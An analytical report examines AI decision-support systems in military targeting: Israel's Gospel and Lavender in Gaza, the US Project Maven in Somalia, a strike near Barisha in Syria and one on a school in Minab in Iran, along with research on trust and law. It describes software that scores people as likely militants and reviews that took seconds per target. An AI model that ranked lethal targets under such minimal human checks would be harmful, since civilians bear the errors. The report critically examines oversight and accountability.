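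Civilian deaths affected trust most. The highest level of deaths lowered trust by 0.31 on a 0-to-1 scale compared with the lowest level (0 to 2 deaths), which is more than one step on the original five-point scale. The highest precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with moderate precision, and full autonomy lowered it by 0.09 compared with shared human and machine control. International regulation raised trust by about 0.1 compared with no regulation. Whether rivals such as China had adopted the technology made no clear difference.

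These officers clearly didn't trust AI unconditionally, but the survey can't show how they would treat a recommendation. They learned about the technology and the number of civilian deaths at the same time, so their ratings probably mix trust in the system with approval of the result. Someone approving a recommendation has to decide before knowing the result. Lushenko also says the study is about strategic decisions, but the scenario described Army forces adopting a new technology, which could be almost anything.

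A month later Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 university students training to become officers. They trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept inaccurate systems that contributed to the mission. The experiments on advice relied heavily on cadets, so their results may overstate how readily senior commanders would follow a machine. But distrust in a survey may not carry over into a decision, as with the American cadets who openly distrusted a computer's morals.

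### Orders and the feeling of responsibility

Military users also work in a chain of command, which can affect how responsible they feel even without AI. In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020), participants could earn money by giving another person mildly painful electric shocks. Sometimes they chose freely, and sometimes an experimenter ordered them to give or withhold the shock.

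Civilian students had a weaker implicit sense of agency when they followed orders than when they chose freely. Junior cadets showed no such drop, because their sense of agency was already lower than the civilians' when they chose freely. Senior cadets showed a drop like the civilians', but privates did not. Officer training might explain this, but the researchers compared different people rather than following the same cadets over time. They checked whether cadets with a weaker sense of agency had dropped out, but those who left had a stronger one than those who stayed.

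*Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022) is closer to the situation of an approver, who gives orders for others to carry out. Participants either decided for themselves whether to order a shock or passed on the experimenter's order. When they decided for themselves, either a person or a simple robot carried out the order. Their implicit sense of agency was about the same in all these conditions.

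Brain scans showed equally low activity in regions linked to empathy whether participants gave the order or relayed it. Activity was higher in people from an earlier study who delivered the shock themselves. The scans cover only 23 of the 40 people recruited, partly because 12 gave too few shocks to analyse, so the results leave out many of those most reluctant to hurt someone. The robot in the study carried out orders, whereas a system like Maven makes suggestions before anyone gives an order. The study is therefore better evidence about distance from the act of harming than about the effect of machine advice.

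Some military ethicists worry about "moral buffering", in which people leave part of a decision to a machine to protect themselves from guilt, and then take less care. For this to happen, the machine has to make people feel less responsible, and feeling less responsible has to change what they do. The Belgian ratings support the first step, though the effect was small. There is much less evidence for the second.

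The closest evidence comes from *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, a civilian experiment on sharing money. People who involved an AI in the decision gave the other person less, and those who thought the AI bore more responsibility were more likely to involve it. But participants chose whether to use the AI, so the lower payments may partly reflect differences between those who chose it and those who didn't. Deciding how to share money is also very different from deciding whether to strike.

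Legal responsibility doesn't depend on how responsible someone feels. Soldiers have a legal duty to follow orders and a duty to disobey illegal ones, as Caspar and colleagues note. An approver whose rating of their own responsibility falls from 75 to 69 because a machine helped has the same duties as before. An analyst might also feel deeply responsible for a strike that killed a family, even if no court would hold them liable.

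## How were machine-generated targets reviewed in Gaza?

In a real war, reviewers also work under orders about how much to check. Some of the most detailed public accounts of such orders come from the war in Gaza, which began after Hamas-led militants attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. Israeli intelligence officers who had handled machine-generated targets described the work to journalists, almost always anonymously. The Israeli military disputes much of what they said.

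### Gospel and Lavender

Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) mainly recommends buildings and sites. In a Washington Post investigation, *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*, Dwoskin (2024) describes it as software built on hundreds of predictive algorithms that search intercepted communications, satellite images and social-network data, and produce the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other targets. One algorithm looked for a fabric that Hamas used to hide digging for buried rockets. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the "target bank", a store of targets ready to be struck.

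+972 Magazine's *A mass assassination factory* (November 2023) quotes an officer from the division that prepares targets, who said that staff worked from a checklist, had no time to study a target in depth and felt that their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. It also quotes Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, who said that the military used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that a new machine produced 100 a day in 2021.

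The Israeli military announced on 2 November 2023 that Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets. The word "helped" leaves Gospel's contribution unclear, and the first strikes drew on a target bank that analysts had compiled over years. NE Herald's *Lavender and Gospel* quotes a statement in which the military described its goal as a "complete match" between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. Such a match is good evidence that a target is correct only if the person reaches a view before seeing the machine's recommendation.

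Six intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets described the Lavender system in *Lavender*, an investigation for +972 and its sister publication Local Call (Abraham, 2024). They said that the system learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, looked for them in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100. The Washington Post reports that being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise the rating, as could frequent changes of phone or address.

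People chose Lavender's training data and set the rating at which someone became a potential target. One of Abraham's sources complained that the training data included civil defence workers, which made the system more likely to mark civilians.

### Twenty seconds and a man's voice

In earlier wars, officers attacked militants in their homes only if they were senior, and only after cross-checking the evidence on each one. After 7 October the army extended these attacks to every member of Hamas's military wing, so the target list grew from dozens to tens of thousands. About two weeks into the war, according to Abraham's sources, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets and found Lavender 90 per cent accurate. The army then let officers adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence.

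Four of the six sources said that Lavender had marked about 37,000 people. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said this was the peak number of potential targets, and that the number rose and fell with the threshold. It is not a count of people the army attacked.

The sample of 300 names was probably large enough, with a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. It is less clear what the staff measured. By Abraham's account, they checked for "affiliation with Hamas", which also governed Gaza and employed police officers and civil servants. If the staff counted a police officer as affiliated, more than 10 per cent of the people marked could have been outside the military wing.

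The 90 per cent figure also applied only to the threshold in use when staff took the sample. B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold." As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 people score above 80 and 900 of them are fighters. Lowering the threshold to 60 adds another 1,000 people, of whom 600 are fighters. The longer list is only 75 per cent accurate, although the software hasn't changed. Multiplying 37,000 by 10 per cent therefore doesn't give a reliable count of people wrongly marked.

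The sources said the only required identity check for suspected junior militants was whether the target was a man. The military wings had no women, so a woman's voice on the phone meant the machine had made a mistake. B. said he spent 20 seconds on each target at this stage and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval."

This check would catch a phone that a militant had given to his wife, but not one he had given to his son or brother. B. said phones passed to other men accounted for most of Lavender's mistakes. A civilian man the system had wrongly marked would pass the check however carefully the reviewer listened.

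After the 20-second review, staff still had to estimate civilian harm and choose a weapon, but the sources told +972 Magazine that software did much of the estimating. It took the number of people who lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood believed to have left. If half had left, a house with ten residents counted as five people, and nobody watched the house to check how many remained. Two sources said that the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior suspect, and B. said that the limit fell to five for a time before rising again.

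Another program, Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked person entered his home. One source described an alert at 8 p.m. and a strike at 3 a.m., by which time the man had moved elsewhere with his family. Two other families with children were in the building. The sources said the army also stopped checking whom it had killed in strikes on junior targets. Reviewers therefore had little chance to learn from these strikes how often Lavender was wrong.

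The sources disagree about how long this lasted. One said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two, which is hard to reconcile with an approval that came about two weeks into the war. Another described the list expanding over the following weeks.

### The Israeli military's reply

In a statement to *The Guardian*, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It said Lavender was "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack." According to the statement, IDF directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the IDF's additional restrictions. They also require commanders to weigh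 the expected military advantage of each strike against the expected civilian harm. The IDF rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

Some of this is compatible with the officers' testimony. A database can include a score for each person, and staff can treat a list as sufficient even if it is formally unconfirmed. The directives may require an independent examination that some units skipped or considered complete once they had heard a man's voice.

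The IDF's denial that it uses software to predict who is a militant is harder to accept. Abraham obtained slides and footage from a 2023 lecture by the head of the data science centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The slides show a system that rates people by their similarity to known militants, and the speaker said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold." He didn't name Lavender in the remarks Abraham quotes, but the IDF's denial covers any such system. He also stressed that people made the final decisions.

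In a later paper (2024, updated October 2026), the IDF describes Gospel and Lavender as tools for intelligence work and disputes reports that they select targets autonomously. This doesn't answer the officers' main complaint, which was about how little people checked. The officers described people setting the threshold, making a brief check and ordering the strike.

### The Washington Post investigation

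The December 2024 investigation drew on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. It describes a more varied process than Abraham does, but many of its details support his account.

| Question | Abraham's sources | The Washington Post's sources | IDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does Lavender produce? | A rating from 1 to 100 | A percentage score for likely membership of a militant group | Cross-referenced intelligence, with no prediction |
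| What did reviewers have to check? | For junior suspects, only that the target was male | One piece of human intelligence instead of two, and at times only that the target was male | Whether the target meets legal definitions and IDF restrictions |
| How long did it take? | About 20 seconds for one officer's check | Three minutes to five hours, for Gospel and Lavender targets | No figure |

One soldier told The Washington Post that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division had attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions. Another person said that halving the intelligence work was acceptable in war, but that "they sometimes cut all the work."

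Senior commanders received reports that didn't show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. An analyst could open the evidence behind a prediction, but a former senior official doubted that even the people preparing the reports always knew which findings came from an algorithm. These commanders couldn't adjust their trust to the machine's accuracy because they didn't know when they were relying on it.

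The same soldier described how his unit estimated civilian harm for a campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Software used mobile phones to estimate how many people were in a district, then divided that figure by the number thought to live there. A result of 25 per cent or less produced a green light, and the case could go to a commander. Suppose 10,000 people normally live in a district and the software detects 2,000 phones. If it counts one person per phone, the result is 20 per cent and the light is green. But if each phone's owner is at home with two children who have no phones, 6,000 people are still there. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

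Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, uses the reports on Lavender and Where's Daddy? to divide verification into three parts: legal qualification (deciding which kinds of people the army may attack), classification (deciding whether a particular person is one of them), and identification and location (confirming that the man in the house is that person). Israeli soldiers used facial recognition to compare photographs of people in their homes with images in Lavender's database. The matches seemed accurate, but they only established who was in the house, and some soldiers worried that nobody had confirmed that these people were still active militants.

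### Were the reviewers too hurried?

Kahn and colleagues attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders accepted. They also argue that early reports that reviewers had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, but they cite only the Washington Post investigation for this.

That investigation doesn't refute the claim that reviews took seconds. The review times it reports, from three minutes to five hours, cover targets from both systems, and it says that reviewers at times had to confirm only that a target was male. An army could require hours of review for a suspected tunnel and seconds for a suspected junior fighter. The times in the two accounts may also refer to different stages of the review.

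Their point about confidence levels is much stronger, and Abraham's sources support it. The sources described commanders who accepted a known error rate, lowered the confidence threshold when targets ran short and fixed in advance how many civilians a strike could kill. One intelligence source defended the policy, saying that verifying a junior militant wasn't worth the staff time and that the army should accept the machine's margin of error.

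Workload doesn't fully explain the short checks. B. said he did dozens a day, and even 60 checks of 20 seconds each take only 20 minutes. He presumably had other duties, but he seems to have had time to check each name for longer.

Staff numbers also suggest that reviews took seconds because the rule required so little. The Washington Post reports that about 300 soldiers worked in the target centre around the clock. If 100 were on duty at any time and only ten of them vetted names, those ten could have spent nearly 14 minutes on each of the 37,000 names over 35 days. This is only a rough illustration, because B. and his colleagues may not have been part of that centre.

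Another investigation found that, before the army began adopting Lavender's lists automatically, it had loosened its limit on how many people officers could endanger in an airstrike. For *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, Kingsley (2024) and colleagues at *The New York Times* interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials. At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, military leaders issued an order that let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 people in each airstrike. JTA, a Jewish news agency, reports that the army admitted to the newspaper that it had changed its rules of engagement but maintained that it had kept to the law.

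The IDF had told *The Guardian* that its legal policy on who counts as a lawful target did not change during the war. Both statements could be true, since an army can keep its definition of a fighter while allowing more civilian deaths for each fighter it targets. But someone who read only the statement to *The Guardian* could easily conclude that nothing important had changed.

In The National's *Israel's AI targeting of Gaza criticised for potential analytical errors* (2024), David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, had also argued that if things were going wrong, it was because people had "the wrong rules, not because the machines are malfunctioning." This is mostly persuasive, but the effect of the rules depended partly on the machines. Without software, an army couldn't have scored most of Gaza's population, so a rule that allowed attacks on every junior militant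 would have produced far fewer names.

### Over-trust or a low standard of proof

Suppose an order requires a reviewer to confirm each of Lavender's names with one human source. A reviewer who sees a high score, assumes the source exists and signs is showing automation bias, because they have trusted the machine more than the order allowed. If the order requires only that the target be male, a reviewer who hears a man's voice and signs has followed it correctly, though a civilian may die in either case.

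B. mostly resembles the second reviewer. He knew that Lavender was wrong about one time in ten and that his own check added almost nothing. He said that he trusted "a statistical mechanism" more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Believing that a machine is right nine times in ten isn't automation bias if it is right that often. A reviewer whose reliance is calibrated knows how likely the machine is to be wrong, but someone still has to decide what risk of error is acceptable before bombing a house.

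The soldiers who attacked without any corroboration are more like the first reviewer, if the rule at the time still required one human source. Even then, they may have been obeying an informal instruction from a superior, and the published testimony doesn't show whether they were.

The two faults can also occur together. If B. still believed the 90 per cent figure after commanders lowered the threshold, he was over-trusting the machine while following his orders. Commanders may also have over-trusted it when they approved its lists based on one sample, in which case they were ordering everyone else to act on their mistake.

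Teaching B. to be more sceptical would have changed little unless he also had the authority to delay approving a target and look for more evidence. A stricter order won't help either if reviewers approve targets without doing the checks it requires. Whether an order that requires so little checking is lawful depends on the duty to verify targets, which applies to commanders as well as reviewers.

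### What anonymous testimony can establish

According to The Washington Post, it is a crime in Israel to describe military technology without the government's approval. Officers therefore have a good reason to stay anonymous, but their anonymity prevents outsiders from checking where they served or what they could see. Several admitted to serious acts of their own, which gives their accounts some weight. But they also had motives for speaking. B., for example, said he came forward partly because he thought the bombing would endanger Israelis in the long run.

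The number of independent witnesses is unclear. +972 shared its accounts with *The Guardian* (Fortune, 2024), so the *Guardian* story is not separate confirmation, and some people may have spoken to both +972 and *The Washington Post*. The male-only check is still among the better-supported claims, because both +972 and the *Post* report it and several people described it to +972. The 20-second figure appears to come only from B., who was describing his own work.

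This testimony is good evidence that some officers reviewed targets this way and believed their orders allowed it, but it can't establish how many units did the same, what share of strikes began with Lavender or how many people died because the system had marked the wrong man. Casualty records don't answer these questions either. The monitoring group Airwars documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people, according to its *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*, but any of them could have followed a wrong identification, or a correct one under a rule that permitted those deaths.

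The IDF's statements come from a named institution and are good evidence of what its directives require, but they have a similar weakness because outsiders can't compare them with what reviewers did. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the evidence points to an emphasis on speed over accuracy, but that nobody can fully judge the claims without access to the systems. The most useful records would be the threshold in force on each day, the written instructions to reviewers and the log of what each reviewer opened before approving a name.

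## What does the American record in Somalia, Syria and Iran show?

The Pentagon rarely discloses which of its strikes used AI, so journalists and monitoring groups have relied on casualty counts, interviews and leaks from official inquiries. Their findings cover a bombing campaign in Somalia, a helicopter attack in Syria and a missile strike on a school in Iran.

### Somalia before and after December 2017

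According to Manson's book on Project Maven, the project's detection software, the forerunner of today's Maven, reached Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Developers had first trained its algorithms on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Colin Carroll, who led the software's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars such as those in Iraq and Afghanistan. Manson writes that mistakes there carried less operational risk.

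*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars and The Intercept, compared the two years before that date with the two years after it. Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007. The figures below come from a summary of the investigation, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except the third row, which follows from the first two.

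| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to American forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The death toll tripled mainly because the number of strikes more than doubled. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The extra strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate accounts for the other 19.

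The higher rate could be due to chance alone. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. With so few cases, the gap of roughly six percentage points between the rates has a margin of error of about eleven points.

The rules for strikes also changed in March 2017, nine months before the software arrived. According to The Intercept (2020), President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed a rule requiring near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not harm civilians. The "before" figures therefore cover about 15 months under the strict rule and nine months under looser ones, while the "after" figures all come from after the change. Looser rules could have led to more strikes, and more harm per strike, even without the software.

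The Intercept (2019) reports that Amnesty International blamed the broader mandate for creating the conditions for incidents such as a strike on 12 November 2017 that killed three civilian men. The strike came weeks before Project Maven arrived. Amnesty also dates the sharp increase in bombing from early 2017, according to Mail & Guardian's *Civilian body count grows as US intensifies its war in Somalia* (2019). Shabibi adds that, around the same time, lower-ranking commanders became able to approve strikes and the military made more use of private contractors.

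Comparing deaths per strike doesn't isolate the software's effect either, because finding more targets was one of its purposes. If it led to some of the extra strikes, it contributed to the deaths they caused, even if the military took as much care with each strike as before. With 2.4 times as many strikes, deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58 per cent to keep the total at 25.

The number of strikes that used the software is classified and may have been small. Special operators in Somalia disconnected the first algorithms because they found them useless. Manson puts the first models' detection accuracy below 30 per cent in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 per cent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, since the training footage came from there. But if operators often worked without the software, US forces were fighting without AI for much of the "after"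 period.

It would be fairer to compare April to November 2018 with the same months of 2017, when the looser rules applied but the software hadn't arrived. But that comparison would rest on few strikes, and it couldn't separate the software's effects from those of the contractors or the new approval rules.

The counts are reasonable but incomplete. *Back Again* (2023), a study of American strikes on al-Shabaab, explains that Airwars combines news reports, military statements, research by other organisations, replies to freedom-of-information requests and Somali posts on Twitter. US Africa Command claimed 245 of the 329 likely American airstrikes in that data. The rest depend on outside reporting, which may have become more thorough as the campaign drew attention.

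General Stephen Townsend, who later led Africa Command, wrote in 2017, while commanding the coalition against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, that Airwars' assertions were "often unsupported by fact", according to Somaliland Current. But official denials have also proved wrong. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* records that Africa Command took a year to admit that a strike in April 2018 had killed civilians, after repeatedly denying it.

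Shabibi concludes that no evidence shows that introducing AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data support that conclusion, but they don't show that the software increased harm. The headline of The Intercept's version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), could easily give readers that impression.

Repeating the comparison with today's Maven would be even harder. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Africa Command had acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia in 2026 by 3 December, but had stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of possible civilian harm in 2025.

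### A car near Barisha

In October 2019, two friends were driving a 35-year-old labourer named Barakat through the Syrian village of Barisha. By his account, the three were going home from work at an olive press. About 300 metres away, American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, and most of the American surveillance was directed at the compound.

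Project Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. A third man, Barakat, lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

The American military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. After an investigation by NPR, the American public radio network, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results. The software's role in the attack became public only in 2026, in Manson's book, which appears to be the only source for it.

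If her account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle. Somebody still had to judge who was inside and whether the car threatened the raid. The published accounts don't establish what the commander saw after the detection, how long he had or whether anyone looked for weapons, so it would be premature to call this automation bias.

The detection still mattered, because the car would probably have driven on if nobody had noticed it. If the men were fighters approaching the raid, the software prevented an error of omission that could have led to American deaths. If they were labourers, it drew an armed force's attention to three people who would otherwise have got home. The unpublished review might establish which they were. Without it, the case can't count as a success or a failure for the software.

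### The school in Minab

At about 10:45 a.m. on 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported that two cruise missiles killed 157 people, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died.

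American responsibility for the strike is well established. In March a preliminary military inquiry found what *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) calls a "targeting error". On 19 May Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, conceded that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026).

In September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that this strike and one on a sports facility were war crimes, according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). Zhang's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran That Killed 123 Children* (2026) reports that the mission described the sites as "clearly identifiable" as civilian. The mission had written to Washington three times without a reply, so its findings probably rest on evidence from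 outside the American targeting process. They reveal little about what staff saw on their screens.

The Pentagon's inquiry could answer that. Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent. An official explained the delay since then by saying the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October the Pentagon planned to withhold them until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). The findings don't appear to have been released since, so most of what follows comes from anonymous officials.

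The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images analysed by Amnesty show that it had been inside the compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, Air Force Times reports. The wall had been there for at least nine years when the missiles hit. By then the school had a website and was active on social media.

American records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. In March, officials familiar with the inquiry said one likely reason was that the Defense Intelligence Agency had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on other countries and treated Iran's navy as a lower priority, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. A file on a minor naval base could easily go years without review.

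People had several chances to correct the outdated intelligence. An analyst flagged the changes at the site in 2019, but nobody saw the note, and the relevant computer systems did not exchange data, according to The Decoder, which cites the Los Angeles Times. Three sources told CNN that staff ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence for the sake of "expediency". The warnings were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. The two accounts are compatible, because staff could have known that the file was old without knowing that it was wrong.

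*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the compound was probably on a list compiled by Central Command over decades and scrutinised by military lawyers. Reviewers should also have made a final check in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they noticed anything odd, they would commonly request a computer-vision comparison of old and new satellite images, but it is unclear whether anyone did so here. This is how the procedure normally works, and no public record shows which checks staff carried out on this site.

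People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site before the strike. Bloomberg linked their absence to staff cuts and to decisions that affected the team's role, EconoTimes reports. A specialist might have found the school with an internet search. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued in March that the military had clearly failed to take all feasible precautions and that the strike was more than a blameless mistake.

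### Did Maven play a part in Minab?

Investigators considered whether AI models or other data-processing software had caused the error, but officials said in their first accounts, in March, that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who build target lists and analyse satellite photographs. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Central Command declined to comment on whether AI had a role because the investigation was still open.

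By October, people involved in the review had given Bloomberg a different account. They said that Maven had used the outdated label and included the school among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Work on proposed target lists took minutes, compared with hours in earlier wars.

The accounts conflict less than they seem to. The officials in March were mostly explaining where the error began, in a record that people had failed to update, while Bloomberg's sources were describing how it then led to a strike. Software could have contributed to the strike even if it didn't cause the original error, so Albergotti's conclusion that the initial suspicion of AI had "turned out to be wrong" now looks premature.

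"Recommended" here could mean that Maven classified the site as a likely military target, or that it took the site from an existing list and ranked it in the order of attack. The second seems more likely for a fixed compound that Central Command had listed years earlier. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) also reports statements by senior officials that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets, which fits the second meaning. Together these accounts are better evidence that Maven ranks targets as well as weapons than the conference demonstration is.

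Some press accounts go beyond the evidence. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. That is close to the total number of targets struck, many of which planners had prepared months or years earlier, and the Oman Observer reports that Claude does not create targets directly. No public evidence connects Claude to the choice of the school.

The claim that staff trusted Maven too much is plausible, but it is a judgement by anonymous people and would be hard to prove. If a colleague had typed up the list, the same staff would have seen the same label, "Revolutionary Guard facility", and might have checked it no more carefully. To show automation bias, investigators would need evidence that Maven's recommendation made people skip a check they would otherwise have done. If staff had spent an hour working on the list by hand, someone might have looked at a recent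 photograph, but this is an inference.

If CNN's sources are right, staff accepted the site that software suggested but ignored software warnings that the data was old, so they trusted software too much in one respect and too little in another. The warnings may have come from a platform other than Maven. In both cases staff did what was quicker, which suggests that time pressure or their orders may explain more than their attitude to AI.

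David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He is almost certainly right, since no report suggests that Maven launched anything by itself, but that person could have made the decision without anyone checking the file.

### Does the system make targeting more accurate?

The Pentagon and its supporters have a serious case for Maven, starting with the shortage of analysts to study imagery. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Before Maven, analysts sometimes had to compare printouts from terminals in different places. Maven puts these sources on one map, along with information on friendly forces and civilians, which should help commanders make fewer mistakes.

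The Pentagon's 2023 AI strategy aims for "fast, precise and resilient kill chains", according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). A kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war and helped the military win wars in a "responsible, precise" way.

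Albergotti argues that AI might have prevented the Minab strike, since software could have compared satellite images and found the new wall and separate entrance. This is a good argument for using AI to check targets. But in the procedure he describes, reviewers requested that comparison only after noticing something odd, so it would not have run on a site that looked ordinary to them. Running it automatically on every target with an old file would fix this, but it would also produce false alarms that someone has to examine.

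None of this shows that targeting has become more accurate. The public evidence is mostly about speed and staff numbers, and human analysts did better in the best-known recognition test, from 2024. To demonstrate an improvement, the Pentagon would need to show that a smaller share of strikes hit the wrong people or buildings than before, under similar rules and conditions, and it has published no such comparison.

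Minab doesn't establish the missing error rate either. It was one strike in a campaign that hit more than 13,000 targets, and a system that is usually right could still make one terrible error. But the small number of publicly known errors is weak evidence that errors are rare. This one became public because it killed more than a hundred children, while a strike on an empty shed that the military wrongly listed as an arms store might never be investigated.

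Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars, which can cause horrific accidents but in his view have far fewer fatal ones than human drivers. Researchers can test the claim about cars by dividing crashes by miles driven. The public cannot run a similar test for AI-ranked targets because it has neither a full count of the errors nor the number of targets the software recommended.

### The records that could settle it

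At a congressional hearing in September 2026, Joseph Chapa, a scholar of military ethics and former officer, urged policymakers to ask whether a system's decisions can be audited afterwards. It can be hard to reconstruct how a complex system arrived at a recommendation, so the software has to save the evidence when it makes one. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the same hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control."

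Three kinds of record, linked strike by strike, would answer most of the open questions.

| Record | What it needs to include | What it could resolve |
|---|---|---|
| Machine recommendation | The detection, score or rank, the software version, and the data used with its date | Which of the 153 Somalia strikes used the software, and whether Maven judged the Minab site or only sorted it |
| Human changes | What each person opened, added, rejected or overrode, and when | What the commander at Barisha checked, and who dismissed the warnings before Minab |
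| Outcome | What the strike hit, whom it killed, and whether the identification was right | How often recommendations that people approved were wrong |

The records would have to include recommendations that people rejected, or Maven would look more accurate than it is. They would also have to include strikes planned without Maven, so that analysts could compare strikes with and without it from the same months and under the same rules. The comparison would still be imperfect, because commanders may use Maven more for moving targets, which are harder to identify than fixed ones.

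Secrecy makes such records hard to publish, but an inspector with a clearance could study them and release only the rates. The Pentagon already reports some outcomes to Congress. In its latest report, it accepts that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). Some records of machine recommendations probably exist too, since the people who told Bloomberg that Maven had recommended the school must have had some way of knowing.

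## What do law and military policy require of the person who approves a target?

A commander who approves an AI-ranked target has the same legal duties as one who approves a target that analysts found by hand. The most detailed statement of these duties is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran haven't ratified it, but its three basic duties still bind them as customary law, which comes from the consistent practice of states.

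### Distinction, proportionality and verification

Distinction means directing attacks only at fighters and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A school can become one if troops fire from its roof, and a barracks can stop being one when the troops leave and a clinic moves in. A detection label mostly describes what something looks like, so even an accurate label may not establish whether the object is a military objective.

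If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the Protocol requires that they be treated as one. The 2023 revision of the Pentagon's Law of War Manual directs commanders to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the available information indicates otherwise. Neither document gives a percentage at which doubt ends. An approver who sees "launcher, 90%" still has to decide whether that is enough, and needs to know what the number measures. It might be the software's confidence in how it classified the shape or its past success rate on desert imagery, and neither would establish how anyone is using the vehicle today.

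Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Software can estimate the harm, but a single number can leave out the information the approver most needs. An estimate of five civilians in a house could mean that five people are always home, or that the house is empty half the time and holds ten people the other half. In the second case, watching the house and waiting for the residents to leave could reduce the expected deaths from five to none, but an approver who sees only the estimate has no reason to wait.

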